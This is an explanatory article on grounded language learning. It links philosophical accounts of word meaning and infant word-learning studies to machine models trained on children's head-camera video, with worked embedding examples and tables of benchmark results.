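# Grounded Language Learning: How a Machine Can Link Words to What It Perceives

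## What it takes to know the word "dog"

Grounded language learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to build machines whose words connect to things the machines can see, hear or act on. A two-year-old who knows the word "dog" has made such a connection. The child turns towards a dog on hearing the word and can pick one out in a park full of other things. Researchers call this connection grounding. A word's referent is the thing, or kind of thing, that it picks out. Philosophers gave the main reasons for thinking that grounding words is hard. Developmental psychologists have measured how children do it, and much of the machine research copies their tests.

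### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, gives the standard statement of the difficulty. It describes someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad thought this was difficult but possible, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. In a second version, the learner has no first language. Harnad thought this version was impossible, and that a system with only symbols to work with is in the same position.

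He argued against the view, influential for several decades, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. Such a system would run exactly as before if you replaced "dog" with "X17" throughout. A person reading the output can interpret it as being about dogs, but then the meaning is in the reader's head, as it is with a printed book. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could mean anything to a system that defines them only by other symbols.

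Harnad argued that attaching a camera is not enough, because connecting symbols to the world "in the right way" is nearly the whole problem of cognition. He used horses as an example. A system can tell two views of horses apart, and judge how alike they are, using only some copy of each view. Identifying an animal as a horse rather than a mule or a donkey requires more than that, because horses cast endless shapes on the eye, and these blend into the shapes of other animals. The system needs a filter that keeps the features that reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them, and for most categories it has to learn that filter from experience. Harnad suggested neural networks as the mechanism for this learning. Names then attach to what the filters pick out. Once some names are grounded this way, definitions can supply others, so a learner with grounded words for "dog"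 and "young" can learn "puppy" from a sentence.

### Quine's rabbit

Even a good filter doesn't determine which category a speaker had in mind. In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might mean "animal" or "white". The linguist can check by asking "Gavagai?" in front of other animals and other white things and seeing whether the speaker agrees.

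Quine was interested in rival meanings that this kind of checking can't rule out. "Gavagai" might apply to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, or to parts of a rabbit still attached to it. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit stages and rabbit parts, so the speaker would agree in exactly the same situations whichever meaning was right. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit is also pointing at a part and a stage of it. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" would help, but the linguist would first have to know how the language expresses sameness, which raises the same difficulty.

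A child who sees a parent point at a spaniel and say "dog" faces two kinds of uncertainty, one that more examples can reduce and one that they can't. The word could name the whole animal, its fur, its running or this one pet. More examples help with these: a sleeping dog counts against "running", and the neighbour's poodle counts against a pet's own name. But they can't eliminate "undetached dog part", because such parts are present whenever a dog is. A machine that settled on that meaning would still pass every test that matches words to scenes, so the error is probably tolerable. The ordinary alternatives, such as "fur" or "running", cause the practical problems. Quine also pointed out that someone who says "rabbit" at the sight of a rabbit does not usually add "animal", so a listener cannot tell that the speaker would have agreed to both. A linguist can ask the speaker, but a machine that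 learns from recordings cannot.

"Dog" is a fairly easy word to learn. Quine contrasted "rabbit" with "bachelor", a word people apply when they see a face but could not learn just by looking at faces.

### What children manage, and when

Infants begin to understand words well before they speak. In Bergelson and Swingley's *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns* (2012), parents named one picture in a set, and their babies' gaze showed that they already knew several common words. *Early word comprehension in infants* (2015), by the same researchers, repeated the result with new words and video clips in 49 infants aged 6 to 16 months, and found that comprehension improved markedly at around 14 months. The earliest date is less certain, because *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants* (2019) found such knowledge only where the infants had additional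 cues from word frequency.

Children say words later than they understand them. Rescorla (1980), in *Overextension in Early Language Development*, followed six children through diaries their mothers kept. On average, the children reached ten spoken words at 13.7 months and 75 at 18.4 months, which is a little early. Children understand far more words than they say. Vong, Wang and colleagues, in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), put the average at about 300 words understood by 18 to 24 months, most of them nouns. On two vocabulary checklists tabulated in *Comparing child word associations to adult associative norms*, 98% and 99% of 18-month-olds knew "dog", compared with 50% and 72% for "tiger".

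Knowing a word is also a skill that improves for years. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026) pooled 26 datasets covering 2,555 English-speaking children from six months to five years old. Each child saw two pictures, say a ball and a shoe, and heard "Look at the ball!" Accuracy was the share of looking time spent on the right picture, and speed was how quickly a child shifted to it from the wrong one. Both improved across the whole age range, and older children's responses varied less from trial to trial. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of age, so the gain between one and two years is about as large as the gain between two and four. Children who were faster at the start later built their vocabularies faster, but the researchers found no sign that children whose speed improved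 more also had faster vocabulary growth. Most of the samples came from well-educated families living near universities, so the exact curves may not hold elsewhere.

A toddler who calls a cow "doggie" is overextending the word, which means using it for more things than adults do. The children in Rescorla's diaries overextended about a third of their early words at least once. *Category Development in Early Language* (1981), a second analysis of the same children, describes a girl named Andrea who called cats "dog" for three to four months. She also used the word for horses, bears, a giraffe, a camel and, a few times, a turtle and a frog. By the end of the study she used it only for dogs and one picture of a wolf.

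Andrea showed some understanding of "cat" during the months when she was calling cats "dog", so she may not have thought cats were dogs. Naigles and Gelman (1995), in *Overextensions in comprehension and production revisited*, tested 99 children in two groups, aged about 21 and 27 months. The children heard a word and saw puppets, and the researchers tracked where they looked. When one puppet matched the word, the children looked at it more. When no puppet matched "dog" or "cat", they showed no preference for any substitute, though they did for "cow". Children who overextended words in speech did no differently from those who did not. A naming error may therefore come from a small vocabulary or from trouble retrieving the right word in time, so it may be weak evidence of what the child understands.

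### A ladder of tasks for a machine

Harnad listed what any theory of the mind has to explain: people can tell things apart, handle them, identify them, describe them, and respond to descriptions of them. We can use that list and the tests on children to make a rough scale of how well a machine has learned "dog".

1. **Pick the dog out of four pictures.** This is a forced-choice test, and guessing gives 25%. Vong and colleagues adapted it for machines from a common procedure with children. It always contains a right answer, so a learner that would happily call a wolf "dog" still passes if the other three pictures show a spoon, a chair and a car.

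2. **Recognise a dog unlike any seen before.** A learner whose only dog was a black Labrador on a brown sofa may have attached the word to the sofa. Photographs of single objects on a plain white background, which Vong and colleagues used as a harder test, take the sofa away.

3. **Keep "dog" apart from "wolf" and "animal".** These are separate demands. With "wolf" the learner must refuse a near neighbour. With "animal" it must accept both words for the same creature, and accept that one of them covers more. Trials with no right answer, like those of Naigles and Gelman, are a good check on the refusal.

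4. **Use the word in new sentences.** The learner should understand "the dog is under the piano" without having met that combination, and should tell "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". Harnad's phrase for a stock of names that cannot combine in this way was "an inert taxonomy".

5. **Act on "bring the ball to the dog".** The machine has to find two things, carry one of them to the other, and cope if the dog walks off. Harnad came to regard this capacity to do things with referents as essential to grounding, as he put it in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025).

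A machine need not acquire these abilities in this order. A language model trained only on text can write new sentences about dogs without having seen one, and a robot can carry a ball to a dog while knowing very few words.

### How a machine compares a word with a picture

A written word is a string of letters and a photograph is a grid of coloured dots, so a machine can't compare them directly. Most current systems convert both into a common form, a list of numbers called an embedding. The neural network that turns an image, a sound or a text into an embedding is called an encoder. Embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

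Treat each embedding as an arrow starting from zero. The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, depends only on the angle between two arrows: it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. Suppose one encoder turns the word "dog" into (4, 3), an arrow of length 5, and another encoder turns a photograph of a dog into (12, 5), an arrow of length 13. Their similarity is (4×12 + 3×5) / (5×13) = 63/65, or about 0.97. With invented embeddings for three more photographs, the four-picture test looks like this:

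| Photograph | Embedding | Similarity to the word "dog" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | (12, 5) | 0.97 |
| Wolf | (8, 15) | 0.91 |
| Chair | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Spoon | (−3, 4) | 0.00 |

The machine chooses the highest score and gets the answer right. The choice of measure matters because, by straight-line distance, the chair's point at (0, 1) is closer to (4, 3) than the dog's is. If the dog photograph is removed, the wolf has the highest score, 0.91, and the machine calls it a dog. To reject the wolf, the machine also needs a cutoff, here between 0.91 and 0.97, which the four-picture test does not require.

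The word "animal" raises a different problem, because every dog is an animal but many animals are not dogs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a high score between "dog" and "animal" cannot express this difference, and a system has to get it from another source.

Closeness of embeddings can explain some of the errors children make with words. In *A computational theory of child overextension*, Ferreira Pinto and Xu (2020) ran up to 256 images of each kind of thing through an image-recognition network and averaged the results into one embedding per kind. They combined the visual distances between these embeddings with two other distances: how far apart two things are in a taxonomy, and how readily people associate them. In their model, the chance that a child calls a squirrel "dog" grows with the closeness of squirrels to dogs, multiplied by how often the child hears "dog".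 Children are therefore more likely to use common words for similar things. To model understanding, they dropped word frequency and treated everything in view as equally likely to be meant. With that one change, the model reproduced the finding that children can understand words correctly while still misusing them in speech. They tested the model on 236 overextensions from earlier studies.

The table doesn't show how the embeddings were learned. In a working system, the encoders have to learn to place the word "dog" near pictures of dogs. They most often do this by contrastive learning, which moves the embeddings of items that occurred together closer and pushes the others apart. What the encoders can learn depends on their training data, and researchers have taken four main approaches. Some train on recordings from a child's head camera, which come closest to a child's experience but are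 scarce and messy. Others use captioned images from the web, in larger quantities than any child could see. A third group has robots or simulated agents learn words while acting on objects. The fourth approach uses text alone. If Harnad's dictionary is a fair comparison, a system trained this way should not learn meaning at all.

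## Choosing the experience to learn from

A learner that hears "dog" while a dog is in view gets a clue to the word's meaning, but hearing "time for your nap" with the same dog in view gives no clue to what those words mean. How often the words match what is in view depends on the source of the training data, which can be video from cameras worn by children or adults, instructional video, or captioned images.

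Children's recordings are useful because children do learn language from this kind of experience. A model that learned "dog" from them would provide evidence about how a child might learn the word, which a model trained on a billion web captions cannot provide. Video from adults' cameras is easier to collect and resembles what a wearable assistant or a household robot would receive. The standard collection, Ego4D, has 3,670 hours from 931 wearers. However, adults absorbed in a task are often silent. In instructional videos, people explain what they are doing, so more of the talk is about things on the screen, but the explanation often comes before or after the action. Captions avoid that problem because the writer is describing a picture, but they are the least similar to what a toddler hears.

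### Two collections from children's head cameras

Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) released *SAYCam*, a set of recordings of three children, Sam in Australia and Alice and Asa in the United States, from about six months to at most two and a half years of age. Each child wore a small camera on a headband for about two hours a week. The plan was one session at a fixed time and one at a random time, each lasting until the battery died or 90 minutes had passed. If a child refused to wear the camera, the parents set it down nearby to film. Most of Asa's recordings were made between 7 and 10 in the morning, and his ended early because of the COVID-19 pandemic and the birth of a sibling.

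With so few children, the details of each household matter. Sam's and Alice's families each owned two cats, and Asa's had no pets. A model trained on Sam's recordings may therefore get many more examples of "cat" than of "dog".

College students had transcribed 16.5% of the recordings by hand when the collection came out. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, later transcribed all of the roughly 500 hours (221 from Sam, 141 from Alice and 137 from Asa) with WhisperX, a speech-recognition tool, and got about 266,000 utterances, seven times as many as the students had produced. The tool sometimes invented repeated phrases, which they filtered out. It was also poor at telling speakers apart, so they kept everyone's speech, including the child's.

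BabyView is a newer and larger collection than SAYCam. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, complained that SAYCam's picture was coarse and often blurred, that every frame had a timestamp printed on it, and that its vertical view was too narrow to show the child's hands. To fix these problems, they mounted a GoPro camera upright on a child-safety helmet. Its view is 100 degrees high and 75 wide, so a parent's face and the toy in the child's hands can appear in the same picture. Sensors in the camera also record how the head turns and accelerates. The first release, 2025.1, has about 863 hours from 31 families. The 2026.1 release, which Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, has 2,701 hours from 51 children. After dropping videos that were mostly in languages other than English,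 they had 2,441 hours from 48 children.

That is too much speech to transcribe by hand, so the quality of the transcripts depends on the software. Long and colleagues checked 2,242 utterances from the first release against their own transcripts and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words spoken. For adults talking around children aged 6 to 18 months, the rate was 0.26, or about one error for every four words. For the infants' sounds it was 1.08, or more errors than words, because the software often transcribed babble as words they hadn't said.

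These errors do little harm to some kinds of learning. Long and colleagues trained small language models on about two million words from each of several sources and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, where guessing would score 50%. Models trained on the BabyView transcripts scored 63.5%, and those trained on the same quantity of hand-transcribed family talk scored 63.7%. The errors may do more harm to grounding. If the software transcribes "dog" as "doll", the sentence is still grammatical, but the picture of the dog is paired with the wrong noun.

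### What the cameras leave out

Most of a child's life goes unrecorded. Frank and colleagues assume that a child is awake about 4,000 hours a year. At that rate, the whole 2026.1 release, pooled from 51 children, equals about eight months of one child's waking time. The 221 hours from Sam are about 2% of a child's waking hours up to age two and a half.

The recorded hours are also atypical. Parents decide when to switch the camera on, and they probably choose times with more talk than usual. Frank and colleagues counted 697 utterances an hour and suspect that ordinary life has fewer. For privacy, the BabyView families filmed mostly indoors and left out bath time, so their recordings probably show few dogs met in the street or the park. SAYCam covers a wider range of places because its families also recorded in cars, neighbourhoods and workplaces.

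Neither collection covers a wide range of homes. All three SAYCam mothers were psychologists. In the first BabyView release, 24 of the 31 families had a parent with a graduate degree, seven were families of researchers in cognitive development, and all but two lived in the United States. Many children in the larger release come from high-income households. A model's success or failure on these data is therefore weak evidence about children in poorer homes, who may hear different talk about different things.

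Video also leaves out touch, smell, and the weight of objects. BabyView's motion sensors track the child's head but not the fingers. And a model trained on video cannot intervene in what it sees. The child wearing the camera could pull the dog's tail to see what would happen, but the model only gets footage of what the child chose to do.

Without some of these gaps, the data could not be shared at all. Most earlier head-camera studies did not obtain consent for wide sharing, so other groups cannot use their recordings. BabyView families have six months to withdraw any part of a recording. Researchers get access through Databrary, a repository for developmental video, under an agreement that forbids them to identify the participants or pass the videos on.

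### Measuring how well the words fit the view

Referential alignment is the degree to which what is said refers to something visible at that moment. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) compares it across whole datasets without having people label the scenes. It uses the encoders of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and text from the web, to turn each utterance and each frame into an embedding. It then computes the cosine similarity between each utterance and a frame from the same moment, and repeats the calculation after shuffling the utterances so that each frame is paired with a sentence from some other moment.

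If people mostly talk about what is in view, true pairs should score clearly higher than shuffled ones. If they mostly talk about other things, shuffling should make little difference. The alignment score *A* is the distance between the two sets of similarities:

*A* = JSD(*P* ‖ *Q*)

Here *P* is the distribution of cos(**c**ᵢ, **v**ᵢ), the similarities of utterances **c**ᵢ to their own frames **v**ᵢ. *Q* is the distribution of cos(**c**_π(i), **v**ᵢ), where π is a random reordering of the utterances. JSD stands for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*):

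JSD(*P* ‖ *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The sums run over all possible similarity values. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

A simplified case gives a feel for the scale. Suppose every similarity is either "high" or "low", and that true pairs are high exactly as often as shuffled pairs are low. If that happens 99% of the time, *A* is about 0.92, and anyone who sees only the score can nearly always tell a true pair from a shuffled one. At 75%, *A* is about 0.19. At 56% it is about 0.01, and the score is hardly better than a coin toss. The real datasets cover this whole range:

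| Data | Hours of video | Share of time with speech | Words per utterance | *A* with CLIP | *A* with Perception Encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BabyView 2025.1 | 863 | 78% | 5 | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| Ego4D | 2,550 | 19% | 4 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| HowTo (instructional video) | 1,111 | 70% | 13 | 0.193 | 0.418 |
| Captioned images | none | none | 10 | 0.916 | 0.969 |

The last column repeats the measurement with Perception Encoder, a newer model that can also handle video. The scores are higher, and BabyView and Ego4D swap places, so the measure cannot rank those two. The large gaps are the same with either model. Lin and colleagues tried three other scoring methods, including one that uses a vision-language model to check whether the clip shows what the utterance describes, and the order of the main groups stayed the same. The score for instructional video varied the most between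 methods.

A low score does not mean that parents rarely talk about what the child can see. "Look at him!" may refer to a dog in plain view, but the sentence fits thousands of other frames just as well, so shuffling barely lowers its similarity. The measure also covers only the seconds in which the words are spoken. If a parent says "that was a big dog" after the dog has gone, the remark adds to the apparent mismatch, although a child who remembers the dog could learn from it. Frank and colleagues judged pairs one at a time and estimated that about a tenth of the larger BabyView release was aligned.

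### The same models on four kinds of data

To find out how much alignment matters, Lin and colleagues trained the same models on each of the four kinds of data, keeping the amounts similar. Each text encoder got 1.12 million words, and each vision encoder got about four million images or frames. They then trained the two encoders together on 407,000 to 483,000 picture-utterance pairs. For the captioned images, they started with COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and added web pictures that matched the captions, because COCO alone has too few images to equal the amount of video data.

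They built two kinds of model. One used contrastive learning, and the other learned to generate the sentence from the picture. Neither started from an encoder trained on outside data.

The test has about 3,700 trials. In a word trial, the model gets a noun or an adjective and has to choose the matching picture from two, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The wrong picture for a noun comes from the same category, so the pictures for "dog" may show a dog and a cat. Sentence trials test grammar with pairs such as "The dog is chasing the cat" and "The cat is chasing the dog". Every test word occurs in all four training sets, so no model fails because a word was missing from its data.

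The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs. The lower rows come from a second experiment, in which Lin and colleagues deliberately gave some of the captioned images the wrong captions.

| Training data | Contrastive, words | Contrastive, sentences | Contrastive, overall | Captioning, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BabyView | 53.4 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
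| Ego4D | 50.2 | 51.5 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| HowTo | 60.6 | 51.6 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Captioned images | 68.8 | 64.1 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| Captions, 25% shuffled | 67.8 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Captions, 50% shuffled | 65.3 | 63.9 | 64.6 | 55.3 |
| Captions, 75% shuffled | 64.3 | 58.1 | 61.2 | 50.9 |
| Captions, 100% shuffled | 49.2 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 49.4 |

Both models scored close to chance after training on head-camera video. On nouns alone, the contrastive model scored 52.0% after training on BabyView and 77.5% after training on captions. A standard CLIP model, trained on far more web data, scored 78.8% on the whole test.

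The shuffled rows are the most informative because only the pairing changes within them. The contrastive model lost less than two points when half of its captions were wrong, and it still reached 61.2% with three quarters of them wrong. With every caption wrong, it fell to chance. It probably tolerated so many errors because they were random. Wrong captions pair "dog" with a bus, a pizza and a beach, and these associations cancel out, while correct captions consistently pair it with dogs. The captioning model was much less tolerant and fell nearly to chance with three quarters of its captions wrong.

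Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment drives the differences between datasets. The shuffling shows that alignment matters when everything else is equal, but alignment does not account for the whole gap. Depending on the scoring method, the instructional videos are about as well aligned as captions with between 25% and 75% shuffled, yet the model trained on them scored 56.1%, below even the 75% row. Something besides the pairing must have held it back. The pictures may be one cause, since COCO photographs tend to show whole objects clearly and video frames often do not. The test pictures, which an image generator produced in photographic and cartoon styles, may also look more like COCO than like video from a child's viewpoint. Frank and colleagues later found that models learn far more words from BabyView if their vision encoder is already trained on web images, which also suggests that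 part of the problem is visual.

Natural mismatches may also do more damage than shuffled ones, though the shuffling experiment did not test this. A parent who talks about dinner every evening in front of the same sleeping dog produces the same wrong pairing each time, and these repeated errors do not cancel out.

### Does hearing the names help a model to see?

Many developmental psychologists suspect that the senses help each other develop, so that a child who hears "dog" while looking at various dogs gets better at seeing what they have in common. Lin and colleagues looked for this effect by testing each encoder alone, before and after the joint training, and found essentially none. The combined vision score of the encoder trained on BabyView fell from 45.1 to 44.4 after contrastive training and to 36.7 after caption training. With well-aligned captions, the contrastive model's vision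 score went from 55.4 to 55.5, and the captioning model's fell to 49.0.

The text encoders did no better. Across all four datasets, the largest gain in the combined language score was 0.2 points, and most scores fell. One language test measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to "The banana is yellow" than to "The television is yellow", the sort of fact pictures should teach. The contrastive model trained on captions went from 74.4% to 74.6% on this test.

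These results apply to two training recipes with small encoders, single frames and written transcripts. A model that followed events over time might learn more from the same recordings. Lin and colleagues suggest that better methods would also use gaze and pointing to work out what a speaker means, and would connect words with actions and their effects.

They have turned the problem into a public competition, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge. Entrants must train on BabyView 2025.1 alone. Meta's *What a submission is* rules out other images, video, text or audio at every stage, including the training of the separate encoders, and specifies at least three training runs. Organisers mark an entry as verified once they can reproduce its scores from the code. Meta's *Leaderboard* lists the BabyView baselines beside models trained on the other datasets, with the captioned-image model as the upper reference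 point. Entrants therefore have to raise the score from 53.6% towards 66.5% by changing how the model learns. They cannot use the ready-trained vision encoders that helped Frank and colleagues.

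## Learning to see objects and to hear words

A learner can attach the word "dog" to a dog only if it can pick the animal out of the picture and the word out of the sound. A camera records a grid of coloured dots and a microphone records changes in air pressure, and neither marks where one object or word ends and the next begins. Infants can do much of the visual part of this task before they have language. *BabyVision* (2026), a set of visual tests for AI models, cites developmental research which found that they can already track objects that pass behind other objects and tell shapes and depths apart. Machines can also learn a good deal about sights and sounds before they learn what any word means.

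### Training on pictures without labels

The usual method is self-supervised learning, in which the data supply the right answers and nobody has to label anything. One version works by hiding part of each picture:

1. Cut the picture into small squares, called patches, and hide many of them.
2. Have the network fill in the hidden patches from the visible ones.
3. Compare its guesses with the real patches.
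4. Adjust the network slightly to make the error smaller, and go on to the next picture.

The error is usually the average squared difference between the real values *x*ᵢ and the guesses *x̂*ᵢ, taken over the *N* hidden values:

*E* = (1/*N*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

If a hidden dot has a brightness of 0.8 and the network guesses 0.5, that dot adds 0.09 to the sum. Copying the nearest visible colours gives poor guesses when the hidden area is large. The network can fill in the back half of a dog better if it has learned how dogs are shaped.

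In another version, the researcher makes two variants of a picture, for example by cropping it in two places, and trains the encoder to give both similar embeddings. DINO, a widely used training method, works this way.

Neither version teaches the encoder any names. To find out what it has learned, researchers usually freeze it and train a small classifier on its embeddings of labelled pictures. A high score means that pictures of dogs and cats lie in different regions of the embedding space, though the encoder might not have been able to sort them without the labels.

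### How objects look to a child

Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, ran an object detector over more than three million frames from the first BabyView release. A few kinds of object, such as cups and chairs, took up most of the children's view, and most kinds appeared rarely. Objects were often partly hidden, in clutter or at odd angles. Many kinds, animals especially, appeared mostly as depictions, so the typical dog a child sees may be a drawing in a book.

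Different animals looked more alike in the children's views than they do in standard photographs, and so did different foods. This probably makes it easier to learn to tell animals from food, but it may not help with telling a dog from a wolf.

*Quantifying infants’ everyday experiences with objects in a large corpus* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same recordings, checked the detector against 100 frames labelled by hand. About 71% of its detections were correct, and it found about 81% of the objects. The paper also reports that children tend to learn the names of frequently seen objects earlier. But the link disappeared after controlling for how often children hear each word and how concrete the word is, so seeing an object often may matter little if nobody names it.

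### What an encoder learns from one child's video

*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) showed that generic self-supervised methods could learn useful visual categories from the SAYCam recordings. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) then measured how useful such categories were. Orhan and Lake trained encoders on each child's video separately and on all three children's video together, and tested them on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and marking where they are. They compared the results with those of the same kind of network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs covering 1,000 categories.

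| Training data | Average score, as % of the full-ImageNet model |
| --- | --- |
| Sam, 194 hours | 70 |
| Alice, 141 hours | 67 |
| Asa, 137 hours | 65 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70 |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 66 |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 75 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 70 |
| No training | 19 |

The encoder trained on Sam's video grouped ImageNet's pictures of dogs together, and did the same for birds, vehicles and food, though it was trained without labels. Adding the other two children's video to Sam's made almost no difference, so more video of the same kind may not be enough to close the gap.

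The encoders also depended more on the background than the ImageNet model did. Orhan and Lake suspect that a learner has to see objects against many different backgrounds before it can separate them from the background. That would be a problem for a child's recordings, where the same dog lies on the same sofa every day. Orhan and Lake also trained networks to complete the bottom half of a picture from the top half. The network trained on Sam's video usually got the colour, texture and rough outline right, but the legs it produced for a dog were implausible.

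### Learning objects from motion

These encoders learned from single frames, so they missed a useful clue to which parts belong to the same object. The parts of a dog move together, while the sofa stays where it is. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) built a training task around motion. They took pairs of frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart and cut each frame into 1,024 patches. The network received the whole first frame and a random tenth of the second, about 102 patches, and had to predict the rest.

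A tenth of the second frame's patches is too little to show what a dog looks like, so the network has to take the dog's appearance from the first frame. Those few patches do show where things have moved. The network therefore learns to treat appearance and motion separately.

Once the network is trained, the researchers can find an object by giving the network a made-up second frame. They copy a patch from the dog's back to a new position, keep the corners of the picture unchanged to show that the camera is still, and let the network predict the rest. The network has learned that the parts of an object move together, so in its prediction the whole dog shifts and the sofa stays put. The pixels that moved give the dog's outline. The researchers repeat this in eight directions and combine the results. They use similar methods to extract other information, such as following a point from one frame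 to the next by painting a white dot on it and finding the dot in the prediction.

BabyZWM, one version of the model, learned from 868 hours of BabyView video. It outlined objects about as well as Mask2Former, which learned from photographs with labelled outlines, and slightly worse than SAM2, which learned from far more human labelling. Given a left-eye and a right-eye view, it was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks, even when it was trained on each clip only once and roughly in the order the child had experienced them. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames.

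BabyZWM also scored close to 100% in most categories of a physics test, which covers, for instance, what happens to an object when a hand pushes another into it. The test is fairly lenient, because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame. It is also small, with only 100 pairs of pictures, and it leaves out object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden thing still exists, because two frames are too few to test memory.

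The researchers themselves wrote the procedures for extracting outlines and depth. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given infants similar fixed procedures, while the knowledge they draw on comes from experience. This is a weaker claim about innateness than the view that infants are born with concepts such as "object", but it still assumes something is built in.

BabyZWM has no named categories. It can outline the spaniel and the poodle as separate objects, but its tests didn't require it to treat them as the same kind of thing. The outlines are still useful to a word learner, who can consider whole animals as the meaning of "dog" before considering the fur or the "undetached dog parts" that worried Quine.

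### Giving the learner objects first

*Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such candidates help a model learn words. The researchers started from the model that Vong and colleagues had trained on Sam's recordings, which pairs each utterance with one whole frame. The named object may be missing from that frame or fill only a small corner of it. A dog, for example, may walk in a second after the parent says "dog".

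Their system, BabyMind, adds several frames from around the same utterance. A ready-made segmentation tool has already divided each frame into regions, up to 24 of them. BabyMind links similar regions across the frames, so that the dog in one frame and the dog in the next count as a single object. It then compares the utterance with the whole set of objects, plus an empty entry for the case where the speaker means nothing in view. If *a*ᵣ is how well object *r* matches the utterance, the score for the set is

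*S* = τ log Σ exp(*a*ᵣ/τ)

with τ set to 0.05. Suppose the dog matches at 0.9, a chair at 0.3 and a cup at 0.1. The score is then almost exactly 0.9, although the average is only 0.43. One good match is enough, and the clutter costs almost nothing. A further training term pulls the embedding of the whole frame towards that of the best-matching object, because the final test uses whole-frame embeddings.

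On a four-picture test with 15 words from Sam's recordings, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.8%. It rose most for things that are often small or partly hidden, from 29% to 42% for "basket" and from 26% to 39% for "foot". But it fell from 86% to 75% for "ball" and from 58% to 56% for "cat". Without matching utterances to objects, average accuracy dropped back to 70.3%. Without linking across frames, it was still 72.1%, so most of the benefit came from having regions at all.

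The improvement is 39 more correct answers in 1,500 trials. Silva and colleagues report only one training run per model, so a second run might give a noticeably different figure. On photographs from outside Sam's recordings, the gains were about one percentage point on one collection and less than half a point on another, and accuracy stayed below 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. The regions also came from a general-purpose tool, so BabyMind did not learn to see objects from the child's video. A model like BabyZWM might be able to supply the regions instead.

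### Hiding what the eye misses

Masking random squares of an image works, but a child's eye does nothing like it. Each human eye does have a blind spot, about 5 degrees wide and 7 degrees high, where it receives no image and the brain fills in what is missing. In *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025) trained video encoders on 194 hours of Sam's recordings to fill in the blind spots.

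Their main version hid both eyes' blind spots and everything outside the central 60 degrees of vision. Together, these areas made up 53% of the picture. Keeping the centre is reasonable for head-camera video. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking research in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the middle of the picture. The table compares this version with standard random masking, a version that hid only the blind spots, and a DINO encoder trained on still frames from the same child. The figures give the accuracy, in percent, of a simple classifier trained on each encoder.

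| Encoder | Objects in Sam's video (26 kinds) | Toys (12 kinds) | Movements of toys (12 kinds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO, still frames | 72.8 | 81.1 | 30.4 |
| Random masking, 90% hidden | 58.8 | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Blind spots and edges, 53% hidden | 57.3 | 36.5 | 58.5 |
| Blind spots only, 6% hidden | 45.4 | 27.9 | 55.6 |

The main version did about as well as random masking. When Shi and colleagues froze the encoders and linked them to words, random masking scored 0.7 percentage points higher on the four-picture test. The blind spots seem to contribute little, since hiding them alone gave the worst results on objects. They cover so little of the picture that filling them in is too easy for the model to learn much from it. Most of the useful difficulty came from hiding the edges. The researchers did this to save computing time, and it is less realistic, because people do see things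 at the edge of their vision.

The table also shows a trade-off. The still-frame encoder was much better at telling objects apart, which a learner needs to do to learn "dog". The video encoders were about twice as good at telling a rotation from a slide, which a learner needs to do to learn verbs such as "roll".

### Why it is hard to hear a word

Spoken words run together, without the spaces that separate written ones. Someone who says "where's the doggie going" makes one continuous sound, and any short silences may fall inside a word, as when the lips close in the middle of "puppy". A word also sounds different each time someone says it. Räsänen's (2026) review of the field, *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, lists some reasons: fathers sound different from mothers, a tired mother sounds different from an excited one, and rooms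 add echoes and noise.

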